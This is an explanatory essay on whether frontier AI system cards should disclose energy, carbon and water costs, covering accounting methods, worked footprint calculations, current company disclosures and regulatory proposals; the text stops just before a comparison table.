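# Should environmental costs be reported alongside capability in frontier AI disclosures?

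## What frontier AI disclosures are and how environmental costs are counted

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. When a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI releases one, it also publishes a document, called a system card or model card, with the model's scores on tests of ability, the results of its safety tests and its known faults. Building and running the model uses electricity and cooling water, and on most power grids, generating the electricity emits greenhouse gases. Companies seldom include these amounts in the card. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about whether they should, and much of the disagreement is about how to count them.

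### What a system card contains and who reads it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It covers seven areas: catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts on a user's behalf, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's welfare, and capabilities. The capabilities chapter covers dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, in coding, mathematics, medicine and office work. The table of contents has no entry for energy, water or emissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on similar topics, including false statements, alignment and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* does have a heading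 for sustainability, "Implementation and Sustainability", with a general sentence about efficient chips under it.

Regulators are among the cards' readers. Anthropic ties its testing to a compliance framework that it wrote for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent commentators also read the cards closely and dispute some of their conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the card for the next Claude model chapter by chapter and disputed Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed one of the company's risk thresholds.

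Customers mostly want to know whether the new model is worth the money, and the disclosures include figures on that. Anthropic reports in the September card that the model matches or beats its predecessor on agentic coding tests at roughly half the cost per task. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Price is a poor proxy for energy use because it also has to cover chips, staff and profit, and a company can change it without any change in energy use.

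Anthropic's September card includes more than 25 pages on the model's welfare, so it is hard to maintain that energy does not belong in a document about capability and risk. The better objections concern whether energy figures would be meaningful, and readers need to know how the figures are calculated to judge those objections.

### From computing to electricity, carbon and water

Training is the computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a question or carry out a long task. Engineers measure the energy used by each in watt-hours (Wh). A one-watt device uses one watt-hour in an hour. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a thousand watt-hours, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is a million.

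A figure in watt-hours can't be interpreted without its functional unit, the piece of work it covers. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of inference energy and derived a reference value of 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, compared with 150 Wh for one task delegated to a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software over many steps. "Energy per request" could therefore refer to amounts that differ by a factor of more than 400 unless the kind of request is specified.

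The measurement boundary matters as well, meaning the parts of the system whose energy goes into the figure. Bahi checks each estimate for five components:

- the accelerators, which are the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic
- the rest of the server, including ordinary processors and memory
- machines that stand idle in reserve for busy periods
- cooling and power conversion in the building
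- the manufacture of the hardware

Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant when it counted the first four, and 0.10 Wh when it counted only the active accelerators. Neither figure is wrong, but a competitor that counted only accelerators would look more than twice as efficient as Google even if its prompts used the same amount of energy.

The standard ratio for the building is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. If cooling and other overheads add 50% to the computers' energy use, PUE is 1.5. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), a study mostly by Google staff, put the American average for 2020 at 1.59 and the figure for Google's Iowa site at 1.11. Google now puts the average for all its data centres at 1.09. PUE measures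 only overhead, so a building full of outdated or half-idle chips can still have an excellent score.

Carbon intensity is the weight of greenhouse gas that a grid releases per kilowatt-hour. Methane and other gases are converted to the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming (CO2e). *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints* (Henderson, Hu et al., 2020) gives 820 grams for coal power and 24 for hydroelectricity.

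Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water a site uses for each kilowatt-hour of computing. Power stations consume water too, and the amount depends on the kind of station. Operators do not consistently publish the WUE of individual sites, so *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses ranges from earlier literature.

Three formulas connect these quantities:

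> facility energy = computing energy × PUE
>
> emissions = facility energy × carbon intensity of the electricity
>
> water = computing energy × WUE + facility energy × water used per kilowatt-hour generated

The two halves of the water formula use different energy figures, which people mix up. *Scout* (2026), a framework for teaching programmers about energy and water, warns against multiplying WUE by facility energy, because WUE is normally defined as water use divided by computing energy. Some published WUE figures also include the power stations' water, so adding that water separately counts it twice. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), an early study of AI's water use, applies much the same formula to successive periods, because a yearly average hides changes in cooling needs, which vary with the weather, and in the mix of power stations.

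### A worked example

A small training run might use 50 accelerators for 40 hours, each drawing 500 watts including its share of the server's power. The computing energy would be 50 × 500 × 40 = 1,000,000 Wh, or 1,000 kWh. This example assumes that the building has a PUE of 1.10 and that the grid has the American average carbon intensity used by Patterson and colleagues, 0.429 kg per kWh. It also assumes, using round numbers for illustration, that the cooling towers evaporate one litre of water per kilowatt-hour of computing and that the power stations consume two litres per kilowatt-hour generated.

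Facility energy is then 1,000 × 1.10 = 1,100 kWh. Emissions are 1,100 × 0.429, or about 472 kg. Water use is 1,000 × 1 litre on site plus 1,100 × 2 litres at the power stations, or 3,200 litres in total.

The example below keeps the computing the same but changes the grid and cooling system. The cleaner grid releases 0.1 kg of greenhouse gases and consumes 0.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. The drier cooling system evaporates only 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, but its fans and chillers raise PUE to 1.30. These values are also illustrative.

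| Case | Facility energy | Emissions | Water on site | Water at power stations | Total water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,100 kWh | 472 kg | 1,000 L | 2,200 L | 3,200 L |
| Cleaner grid | 1,100 kWh | 110 kg | 1,000 L | 550 L | 1,550 L |
| Drier cooling | 1,300 kWh | 558 kg | 100 L | 2,600 L | 2,700 L |
| Both changes | 1,300 kWh | 130 kg | 100 L | 650 L | 750 L |

On the original grid, drier cooling cuts the site's own water use by 90 percent, but it cuts total water use by only 16 percent and raises emissions by 18 percent. An operator that published only site water use could present the change as a large improvement. If the power stations consumed more than 4.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, the drier design would use more water in total than the wet one.

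The grid can affect emissions far more than the cooling does. With the original PUE and Henderson and colleagues' carbon intensities, the run would emit 902 kg on coal power alone and 26 kg on hydroelectricity, using the same chips and program to produce the same model. (Those intensities include fuel supply and waste disposal as well as burning, so they are not strictly comparable with the American average.) A carbon figure in a system card would therefore depend largely on which grid the company used.

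### Whose emissions, and under which contract

Corporate carbon accounts divide emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company releases itself, for instance from backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers those from its suppliers and customers. Emissions from the same kilowatt-hour can fall under different scopes depending on who is reporting. Grid electricity is Scope 2 for the owner of a data centre, but Scope 3 for an AI developer who rents the machines. It is also Scope 3 for a firm that pays the developer for answers, which *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) treats as an ordinary purchased service. Adding up the three companies' totals would count the same emissions three times.

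A data-centre owner's Scope 3 emissions also include embodied emissions, which come from making chips, servers and buildings. Patterson and colleagues left these out, as did Henderson and colleagues, who found no good way to assign a share of a chip's manufacture to one experiment. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, regard manufacturing as one of the main contributors and think companies systematically underreport it. Their paper is a review without measurements of its own, so it does not show how large the omission is.

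Emissions from electricity can also be counted in different ways. Location-based counting uses the mix of power stations on the local grid. Market-based counting lets a company include the clean-power contracts it holds. Patterson and colleagues reported that the local grid at Google's Iowa site released 0.478 kg per kWh in December 2020. Deducting the clean power that Google had bought on that grid in the same hour left 0.080 kg. They also noted that Google had bought enough renewable energy since 2017 to match all its data-centre use, and on that basis they counted the remaining carbon from training as zero. For the small run above, the three methods give 526 kg, 88 kg and zero.

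Hour-by-hour local matching is stricter than ordinary market-based accounting, which lets a company count wind power bought on a windy night against electricity used on a still afternoon. Henderson and colleagues ignored clean-power contracts because they may not reflect the power a computer actually draws. The choice of method also affects figures for single prompts. Mytton reports in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google calculated its per-prompt emissions with market-based factors and counted only on-site water. Specialists still disagree about how much credit clean-power contracts deserve.

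### Models, companies and buildings

All of these quantities can apply to one AI model, a whole company or a single data centre, and disclosure proposals differ most in which of these they cover.

Facility-level figures are the easiest to check, since a building has an electricity meter and a water connection. Grid operators and towns with stressed aquifers need these figures. They are of little use for assessing any particular model, because one building may run several models along with email and video.

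A company-level figure combines the footprints of a firm's buildings and offices. It shows whether the firm's total footprint is growing, which a per-answer figure cannot do. If a company halves the energy used per answer while the number of answers grows fourfold, its energy consumption doubles. But the company-level figure doesn't separate AI from the firm's other activities.

Model-level figures would fit naturally beside the benchmark scores in a system card, and they would let a buyer compare two models. They are also the hardest to produce, because someone has to decide how much idle capacity to assign to each model, whether to count failed experiments, and how to divide the footprint of research that several models share. Different companies may also hold different parts of the data. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, Patterson and colleagues calculated energy use of 1,287 MWh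 from the chip power draw, operation count and PUE that OpenAI supplied. But the machines were in a Microsoft data centre, and Patterson's team used the US average carbon intensity to estimate emissions of 552 tonnes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer cloud customers tools that report emissions in all three scopes, but Llopis-Garcia found that, as of October 2026, none discloses AI use at the level of individual models.

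### Where the idea came from

Academics first proposed publishing environmental costs beside performance in 2019. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, trained several language models for up to a day each, sampled the power the chips drew, and scaled up using the training times that the models' developers had published. They assumed a PUE of 1.58 and the average American grid. By their estimate, training BERT, a Google language model, emitted about 650 kg of CO2e, comparable to a flight across the United States. Their most widely repeated figure was 284 tonnes for an automated search for a better model design, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car including its fuel.

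That estimate was 88 times too high. Patterson and colleagues, who had access to Google's records, put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes. Much of the gap arose because Google's researchers had run the search on small stand-in tasks, while Strubell and colleagues assumed they were full-size. Google's efficient hardware and data centers accounted for the rest. The correction favored Google, and only people inside Google could have made it. Patterson and colleagues reasonably concluded that developers should measure and publish their own figures so that outsiders don't have to reconstruct them.

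A less famous part of the 2019 paper has held up better. Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of one of their own earlier projects and found 4,789 training jobs over 172 days, which used nearly 240,000 chip-hours. Training a single model took 120 chip-hours, so a disclosure limited to the final run would have left out almost all of the computing. They asked authors to report training time, computing resources and sensitivity to settings, but did not ask for a carbon figure.

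*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) argued that research should be judged on efficiency as well as accuracy. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, it found that between 75 and 90 percent at each conference aimed for accuracy. It rejected carbon as a measure because emissions depend on the local grid, and electricity because consumption depends on the hardware. It recommended reporting the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), which stays the same wherever the program runs and so allows fair comparison between laboratories.

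Henderson and colleagues disagreed, because in their image-classification experiments the number of operations was often unrelated to the energy used. A model that needed fewer operations could still use more energy. They wrote software that logs energy use during an experiment and drafts a carbon statement, and their own paper included one, which reported 24 kWh of energy and 8 kg of carbon emissions. Of 100 papers they sampled from the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one measured energy and none reported carbon emissions, though 46 named the hardware.

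Both sides had a point. A count of operations is easy to compare between developers but doesn't measure environmental cost. A carbon figure does, but it varies with the location of the data centre. Energy use falls somewhere between the two. By 2022 the Google group favoured reporting emissions. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) recommended stating them in papers so that developers would compete on more than quality. All these proposals were meant for research papers, whose authors could usually log their own machines.

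## What AI developers disclose now

Commercial developers have mostly not taken up these proposals. Three have published the footprint of a single chatbot answer, and the biggest technology companies report emissions for the whole firm. But few developers disclose how much energy it took to train a leading model.

### Training figures in model documentation

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, about the company or its flagship model. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, and the companies could then dispute the results. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the researchers collected public documents with help from an AI agent. The average score fell from 58 in 2024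 to 41 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from a harder test, because only nine indicators carried over unchanged and the researchers made several others stricter.

Three indicators cover the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of the final training run, but none covers the energy used to answer users' queries. The standard is lenient, because a company that rents its machines can earn the point by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the supplier that has it. Even so, ten companies disclosed nothing on any of the three indicators: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Google run their own data centres, so they could hardly have said that a supplier held the figures.

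IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, earned all three points. Meta reported only emissions, which it estimated at 1,999 tonnes for training Llama 4 by location-based counting and zero by market-based counting. AI21 Labs reported energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kWh for its model in the 2024 edition but gave no figure in 2025.

The index also found that developers disclosed the least about computation for the models that, by the research group Epoch AI's estimates, used the most. The good examples are therefore a limited guide to AI's footprint. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat computing as a competitive secret, but they also take IBM's full marks as a sign that secrecy is a choice. IBM's openness is weak evidence of this, since a company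 with a small training run gives away less by describing it.

Outsiders can estimate training energy if they know the type and number of chips a developer used and how long it used them. DeepSeek disclosed its hardware and training time for DeepSeek-R1 and earned four of the nine points for computing. xAI earned one for Grok 3, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned none.

The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists December 2025 as the latest edition. It shows that 30 percent of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier. In a narrower audit, *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the index's indicators to 41 releases of models that anyone can download. A language model made the first pass through the documents, and both researchers then checked every entry. They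 did not score energy, carbon or water, but they scored the computing details from which others could estimate them.

Only two of the 41 releases met the standard for reporting training computation. Some of the others gave chip-hours but did not make clear which stages of training the number covered. Islam and Zaman compared each release with the previous one in the same family and counted ten cases in which a computing detail disappeared and six in which one appeared. DeepSeek had been among the more informative companies about computing in 2025, but it became less open overall, with its total score falling from 6 out of 24 to 5, then 4, then 3 over its later releases.

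Voluntary reporting is no more common among smaller developers. Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing AI models, added an emissions field to its model pages in 2022. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) report in *Hugging Carbon* that less than 0.2 percent of repositories use it, which would be at most about 4,000 of the site's just over two million models. Many of the pages hold copies or converted versions that involved no new training, so the percentage overstates the gap. But the field depends on software that logs power use during training, and developers who didn't run it can't recover the measurement afterwards.

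The recent Anthropic and Google system cards show little progress in reporting environmental costs beyond Google's general remark about efficient chips. The index's findings on xAI and the Chinese developers concern 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced.

Some release documents discuss efficiency in terms that matter to customers, such as speed. In the "Performance and efficiency" section of its November announcement, Anthropic reports that the new model produces text up to 30 percent faster than the previous one. It also sells a fast mode, up to 2.5 times quicker, at double the price per input token. Speed, like price, is a poor guide to energy use. Servers use less energy per answer when they process many requests together, but each user then waits longer, so a faster service may well use more energy for the same text.

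### The footprint of a single answer

Google, OpenAI and Mistral all published per-answer figures in the summer of 2025, but all three are among the ten companies that disclosed nothing on the index's environmental indicators. Google and OpenAI gave no training figures, and Mistral's study covered Mistral Large 2, whereas the index assessed Mistral Medium 3.

Google's account is the most detailed. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified every model behind the Gemini chatbot, including small ones that rank answers or route prompts. They measured power at the machines' power supplies, added the energy of idle machines and building overheads, and divided by the number of prompts. By this method, the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. Accelerators accounted for 0.14 Wh, the servers' ordinary processors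 and memory for 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and building overheads for 0.02 Wh each.

Google's lower figure of 0.10 Wh covers only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of its data centres. The average for accelerators across all its data centres is 0.14 Wh. Including energy use beyond the accelerators raises that average by about 70 percent, and the rest of the gap between Google's lower and higher figures comes from the choice of data centres.

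The median is also unusual. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt, rather than ranking individual prompts by energy use. If a small model answers 60 percent of prompts at an average of 0.2 Wh and a large model answers the rest at an average of 2 Wh, Google's method gives 0.2 Wh, but the mean is 0.92 Wh.

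Google reported the median energy per Gemini prompt, 0.24 Wh, because a small number of heavy prompts would distort a mean. The median is a reasonable way to describe a typical prompt, but total energy depends on the mean, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts does not give Gemini's consumption. Google also reported that the median had fallen 33-fold in a year. It attributed most of the drop to model improvements, which included using smaller models trained with larger ones. Moving the median prompt to a smaller model lowers the reported figure even if the heaviest uses grow.

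The emissions figure, 0.03 grams per prompt, depends heavily on Google's clean-power contracts. Google's market-based rate for 2024 was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, while its location-based rate was 345. Multiplying the 0.24 Wh used per prompt by the higher rate, then adding the 0.01 grams Google counts mostly for making the hardware, gives about 0.09 grams, nearly three times the published figure. The water figure, 0.26 mL per prompt, covers on-site use only.

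OpenAI's disclosure is a short aside in a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which Willison (2025) quotes. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh and 0.000085 gallons of water, or 0.32 mL. He did not name the model, define an average query or state what the figure includes, and he gave no emissions. The energy figure is plausible, since Epoch AI had independently estimated about 0.3 Wh. Altman's figures imply a little under one litre of water per kilowatt-hour, close to Google's on-site rate of 1.15, which suggests that OpenAI, like Google, left out the water used by power stations.

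Mistral commissioned a life-cycle analysis, which counts impacts from manufacturing onwards. It worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the result. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives the impact of a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, as 1.14 grams of emissions, 45 mL of water, and metal and mineral depletion equivalent to 0.16 mg of antimony. It gives no figure for energy.

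Mistral AI reports 20,400 tonnes of emissions and 281,000 cubic metres of water for Large 2 as a whole. The company introduces these figures as the footprint of training but then dates them "after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear what they cover. Wang and colleagues estimated 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000, for training 5,227 popular open models combined. Their method counts electricity but not manufacturing, but it is still surprising that one model's emissions equal a third of that total. Either Mistral's figure covers much more or the outside estimate is too low. Mistral calls its study a first approximation because no reliable inventory exists of what it takes to make an AI chip.

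| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional unit | Median Gemini text prompt | "Average query", undefined | 400-token Le Chat answer |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Not given |
| Emissions | 0.03 g | Not given | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 0.32 mL | 45 mL |
| Counted | Servers, idle machines, overheads; manufacture of hardware (emissions only) | Not stated | Servers, cooling, manufacture of hardware |
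| Left out | Training, outside networks, users' devices, water at power stations | Not stated | Users' devices; training (in separate total) |
| Electricity emissions | Market-based | Not given | Location-based |
| Outside review | None; internal study | None | Two consultancies |

On these figures, a Mistral answer causes 38 times the emissions of a Gemini prompt. Using location-based counting for Google cuts the ratio to about 12. The remaining gap could come from a dirtier grid, a larger share for manufacturing, longer answers or a less efficient model, and nobody outside Mistral can tell which without its energy figure. Gemini may be the better choice for a buyer, but the published figures are not enough to establish that.

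Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025) gave Mistral's disclosure a B, Google's a B-minus and OpenAI's a D, but acknowledged that the grades were subjective. Its sharpest criticism is that none of the three companies published the number of queries, which readers would need to work out a total. Google's figures are also hard for outsiders to check, because its own chips, unlike Nvidia's, have no public tool for reading their power use. Hugging Face estimated a total for Gemini by multiplying Google's median per-query figure by an assumed number of queries, which works only if the median equals the mean.

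### Emissions of whole companies

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft publish company-wide emissions, with no separate line for AI. Google reported using 32.7 million MWh of energy in 2024.

Anthropic and OpenAI had published no emissions figures, sustainability reports or net-zero pledges by August 2026, when both were preparing to sell shares to the public. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) found that both companies were getting ready for a California law that requires large firms to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions. Anthropic had hired Watershed, a carbon-accounting firm, and was advertising for a director of infrastructure and energy accounting. OpenAI was coordinating with its data-centre partners and looking for a head of environmental and social reporting. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed water scarcity as a business risk in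 its share-sale documents but had not addressed emissions there.

California's deadline was 10 November 2026. Six days later, Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had ever released a carbon report before the deadline, and it cited no figures from any new filing.

The filings may contain little about AI. Both companies rent most of their computing from firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and Raimonde and Maxwell point out that the two companies could classify the resulting emissions as Scope 3. California had planned to require Scope 3 reports from 2027, but a federal appeals court ruled against that requirement hours before the November deadline. If the ruling stands and the companies choose that classification, they could comply while omitting most of the emissions from training and running their models.

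## The case for reporting environmental costs with each model release

Even a complete company-wide emissions report would not let anyone compare two models, so some researchers want developers to publish environmental figures for each model. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. Legal researchers wrote the paper with Boris Gamazaychikov and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, who measure AI's energy use. The paper's central demand is that "model providers must publicly disclose energy and water consumption during inference operations".

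António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also wants disclosure, though he gives less detail. In his *Secretary-General's special address at London Climate Action Week* (2026), he said that AI "must be honest about what it costs us now". He did not mention model releases, so he agrees with the researchers that the figures should be public, but not necessarily on where they should appear.

### Scores without costs

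Two models can earn similar benchmark scores while using very different amounts of energy. Readers can't see this difference in a system card that gives only the scores, so a developer that publishes the scores should publish the energy use as well. Schwartz and colleagues made this argument about research papers in 2019. The argument is stronger now that many models "reason" by writing out long intermediate steps before answering. Hugging Face's AI Energy Score project runs models on the same tasks and chips. Ebert and colleagues report from its results that reasoning models use on average 30 times as much energy as models without reasoning.

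A data centre's electricity meter can't show this. According to the same paper, a data centre that runs simple searches and one that runs long chains of reasoning could have identical reported emissions.

Strictly, the argument supports publishing the energy used in the benchmark run, which a developer can log during the test. Average energy use in service is a different quantity, because customers' requests seldom resemble test questions. Ebert and colleagues want both figures published, with an independent body running standard tests modeled on the AI Energy Score. Luccioni and Gamazaychikov publish the Score's results, so they have some stake in which framework regulators choose.

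### The moment of choice

Buyers compare models when a new one comes out, using the scores and prices in the launch documents. Once a firm has built a model into its software, switching takes time and money. Energy figures in an annual report arrive too late for many buyers, so developers should put them in the launch documents instead.

Ebert and colleagues apply similar reasoning to consumers. They want providers to display a rating of one to five stars, like the label on a refrigerator, on their home pages and again at sign-up. They would introduce it through the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, which already provides for a reparability score on some goods. Such labels may or may not change what people buy.

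On release day, however, a developer has no record of how people ordinarily use the model, and energy per answer can fall quickly afterwards. Google's median fell 33-fold in a year. At a steady pace, that would be nearly sixfold in six months, though the figure for any one model would probably change less. A figure published at launch should therefore include a date after which it is no longer treated as current.

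### Customers' own carbon accounts

To include purchased AI answers in its Scope 3 emissions, a firm needs to know the energy used per token and which grid supplied it. Only the developer and its cloud host have that information, so the firm has to guess if they don't publish it.

Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* how much emissions estimates can vary. Most of these researchers work at Watershed, the carbon-accounting firm that Anthropic hired, which would benefit from better data. Their example is an imaginary finance company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model and processes 17.6 billion tokens.

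| Method | Estimated yearly emissions |
|---|---|
| Spending × average emissions per dollar for the data-processing industry | 13.4 tonnes |
| Tokens × one energy figure, with national averages for buildings and the grid | 9.1 tonnes |
| Tokens read and tokens written counted separately, with the regional grid | 5.4 tonnes |
| Google's published figure per prompt, used as a stand-in | 4.5 tonnes |

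All four estimates are location-based or close to it. Crediting clean-power contracts lowers the last one to 3.2 tonnes, about a quarter of the spending-based estimate.

The last two rows are close but not independent, because Bistline and colleagues derived the energy figures in the third row mainly from the Google prompt data that they used in the fourth. The imaginary company's supplier is unnamed and may be nothing like Google, so the company's true emissions could lie outside the whole range. Training adds more uncertainty, since it accounts for 5 percent of the total if the model processes a quadrillion tokens in its lifetime and 83 percent if it processes ten trillion. No frontier developer discloses how many tokens its models process in their lifetimes.

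Watershed's team also argues that developers would gain from publishing. Research they cite by Oviedo and colleagues found that laboratory benchmarks overstate the energy that commercial services use by 4 to 20 times, mainly because they leave out efficiencies such as processing many requests together. A developer that published good figures could therefore reduce the emissions its customers report. The research covered models that anyone can download, so applying it to Claude or GPT is an assumption. If the incentive were very strong, more developers would presumably have published by now.

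In Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026), Gamazaychikov predicted that pressure from consumer brands and other corporate clients would lead to more disclosure, and said he did not expect regulation soon.

### Company totals

The biggest technology companies don't list AI separately in their emissions totals, so estimating its footprint requires another figure. Cloud customers have the same problem on a smaller scale when a monthly emissions report combines AI with other services. Bistline and colleagues suggest splitting those emissions among the services according to either computing use or revenue. The two methods can give quite different answers because AI services are expensive relative to the electricity they use.

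This is the weakest of the four arguments for model-level reporting. It supports a separate line for AI in company accounts, which is a much smaller request than a figure for every model. It also barely applies to Anthropic or OpenAI, which do little besides AI, so their company totals would need hardly any separating out, provided they included rented machines. To justify model-level figures, supporters must also show that models within one company differ a lot, which brings them back to the argument about scores.

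### The UN initiative and the Antalya pledge

Guterres announced the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative in his London speech on 23 June 2026. It asks every major AI company to measure and publish the carbon, water and land footprints of its systems, and to commit to running all its data centres on renewable power by 2030. According to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026), the aim is to make impacts comparable across companies. But neither the speech nor the announcement specifies a unit, a measurement boundary or a reporting date, so companies could comply with figures as hard to compare as those from Google and Mistral.

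The launch announcement does not name any company that had joined. Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, told Axios before the launch that every company building data centres should disclose its footprint, preferably under a common standard. But Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, ranked Amazon last for transparency among the four largest companies, partly because it does not publish its electricity use. The initiative is voluntary and may soon lose its main advocate, Guterres, whose term expires at the end of 2026, according to E&E News' *UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels*.

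A second voluntary scheme, the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, followed at COP31, the UN climate conference in Türkiye. The conference presidency and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched it on 16 November. Signatories agree to support assessing and reporting AI's environmental impacts, but the text "create[s] no new obligations". Governments can tick an optional box to "progressively request" energy and environmental data from AI providers. ITU (2026) described an initial coalition of governments, companies, research institutions and civil society groups. On 17 November, bdnews24, a Bangladeshi news site, ran the headline *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026).

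### Thresholds for training runs and large services

Bahi and colleagues want binding rules that apply only above a certain size. Developers would have to disclose the energy used in pre-training, the main stage of training, for any run above 10²³ FLOP. Services that handle more than 10 million queries a day would have to report their total Scope 2 energy, emissions and power usage effectiveness (PUE) every quarter. Bahi and colleagues also want developers to include training computation, energy and emissions in all model documentation, which comes closest to a requirement for system cards.

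A reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP is meant to cover large training runs while exempting most research experiments, and developers can calculate a run's FLOP from their logs without revealing the model's design. The threshold is low by current standards. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so the rule would cover every frontier model and many far less capable ones. At GPT-3's efficiency, 10²³ FLOP uses roughly 400 MWh of electricity, and newer chips need much less.

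The rule for services has two flaws. First, queries differ too much in size for a simple count to work. At the reference values in Bahi's *TokWatt*, 10 million short chat answers use 3.4 MWh, while 100,000 coding-agent tasks use 15 MWh. A coding service could use more than four times the energy of a chatbot at the threshold and not have to report it. Second, the restriction to Scope 2 could let Anthropic and OpenAI leave out the electricity used by rented machines. A threshold in megawatt-hours that covers owned and rented machines would avoid both problems.

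### Public figures for each model in use

Ebert and colleagues propose amending the EU's AI Act to require providers to publish figures on inference as well as training. They consider two designs. In one, providers publish the number of queries, the spread of energy use across queries, and the share of answers that come from a cache of earlier results, which uses far less energy. In the other, providers publish one yearly total for each AI system, covering energy, carbon and water. Ebert and colleagues recommend requiring both because the yearly totals are easy to compare but hard to check.

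With a disclosure in this combined form, a reader could divide total energy by the number of queries to get the mean energy per query, then compare it with the published median. Google's disclosure allows neither step. Providers would also have to name the region where they process each country's requests and say whether the power comes from the grid or on-site generators.

Developers may reply that such figures would expose trade secrets. Ebert and colleagues answer that a rival couldn't infer a model's design from its energy use, because energy use depends on too many hidden factors, such as the model's architecture, how many requests the servers process together, caching and cooling. That is a good answer for energy per query, but not for query volumes, which would show rivals how popular a product is. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that providers may see such details as commercially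 sensitive, but think the public interest outweighs the objection.

### A list of fields for corporate buyers

Bistline and colleagues offer a list for developers to adopt voluntarily, ranked by how much each item would improve customers' accounts. The bracketed values are their examples.

| Priority | Fields |
|---|---|
| Essential | Model family; energy per 1,000 tokens (0.48 Wh); emissions per million tokens, both location-based and market-based; region |
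| Important | Separate energy figures for input tokens (0.40 Wh) and output tokens (1.20 Wh); training emissions per million tokens (0.10 kg); share of on-site generation (2% gas); PUE (1.10); reference period (first quarter of 2026); expiry date (third quarter of 2026) |
| Optional | Emissions from making hardware; accounting method; outside assurance; on-site water per kilowatt-hour |

The reference period is when the developer took the measurements, and the expiry date is two quarters later. Input and output have separate entries because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output tokens one at a time, which takes about three times as much energy per token.

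Training emissions appear only as an amount per token, so a developer could publish them without revealing the size of the training run or how many tokens it expects to sell. That makes disclosure easier for developers to accept, but outsiders could not check the figure.

The list has no separate entry for the measurement boundary (what each figure covers), and the framework's own training estimate shows why it needs one. Bistline and colleagues base that estimate on 7.0 million chip-hours and 11,390 tonnes of emissions, both taken from Meta's model card for Llama 3.3. At 700 watts per chip, those hours use 4.9 GWh, which implies about 2.3 kg of emissions per kilowatt-hour, nearly three times the 0.82 kg emitted by coal power. The emissions figure almost certainly covers more training than the chip-hours do, probably a whole family of models.

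The four sets of proposals compare as follows:

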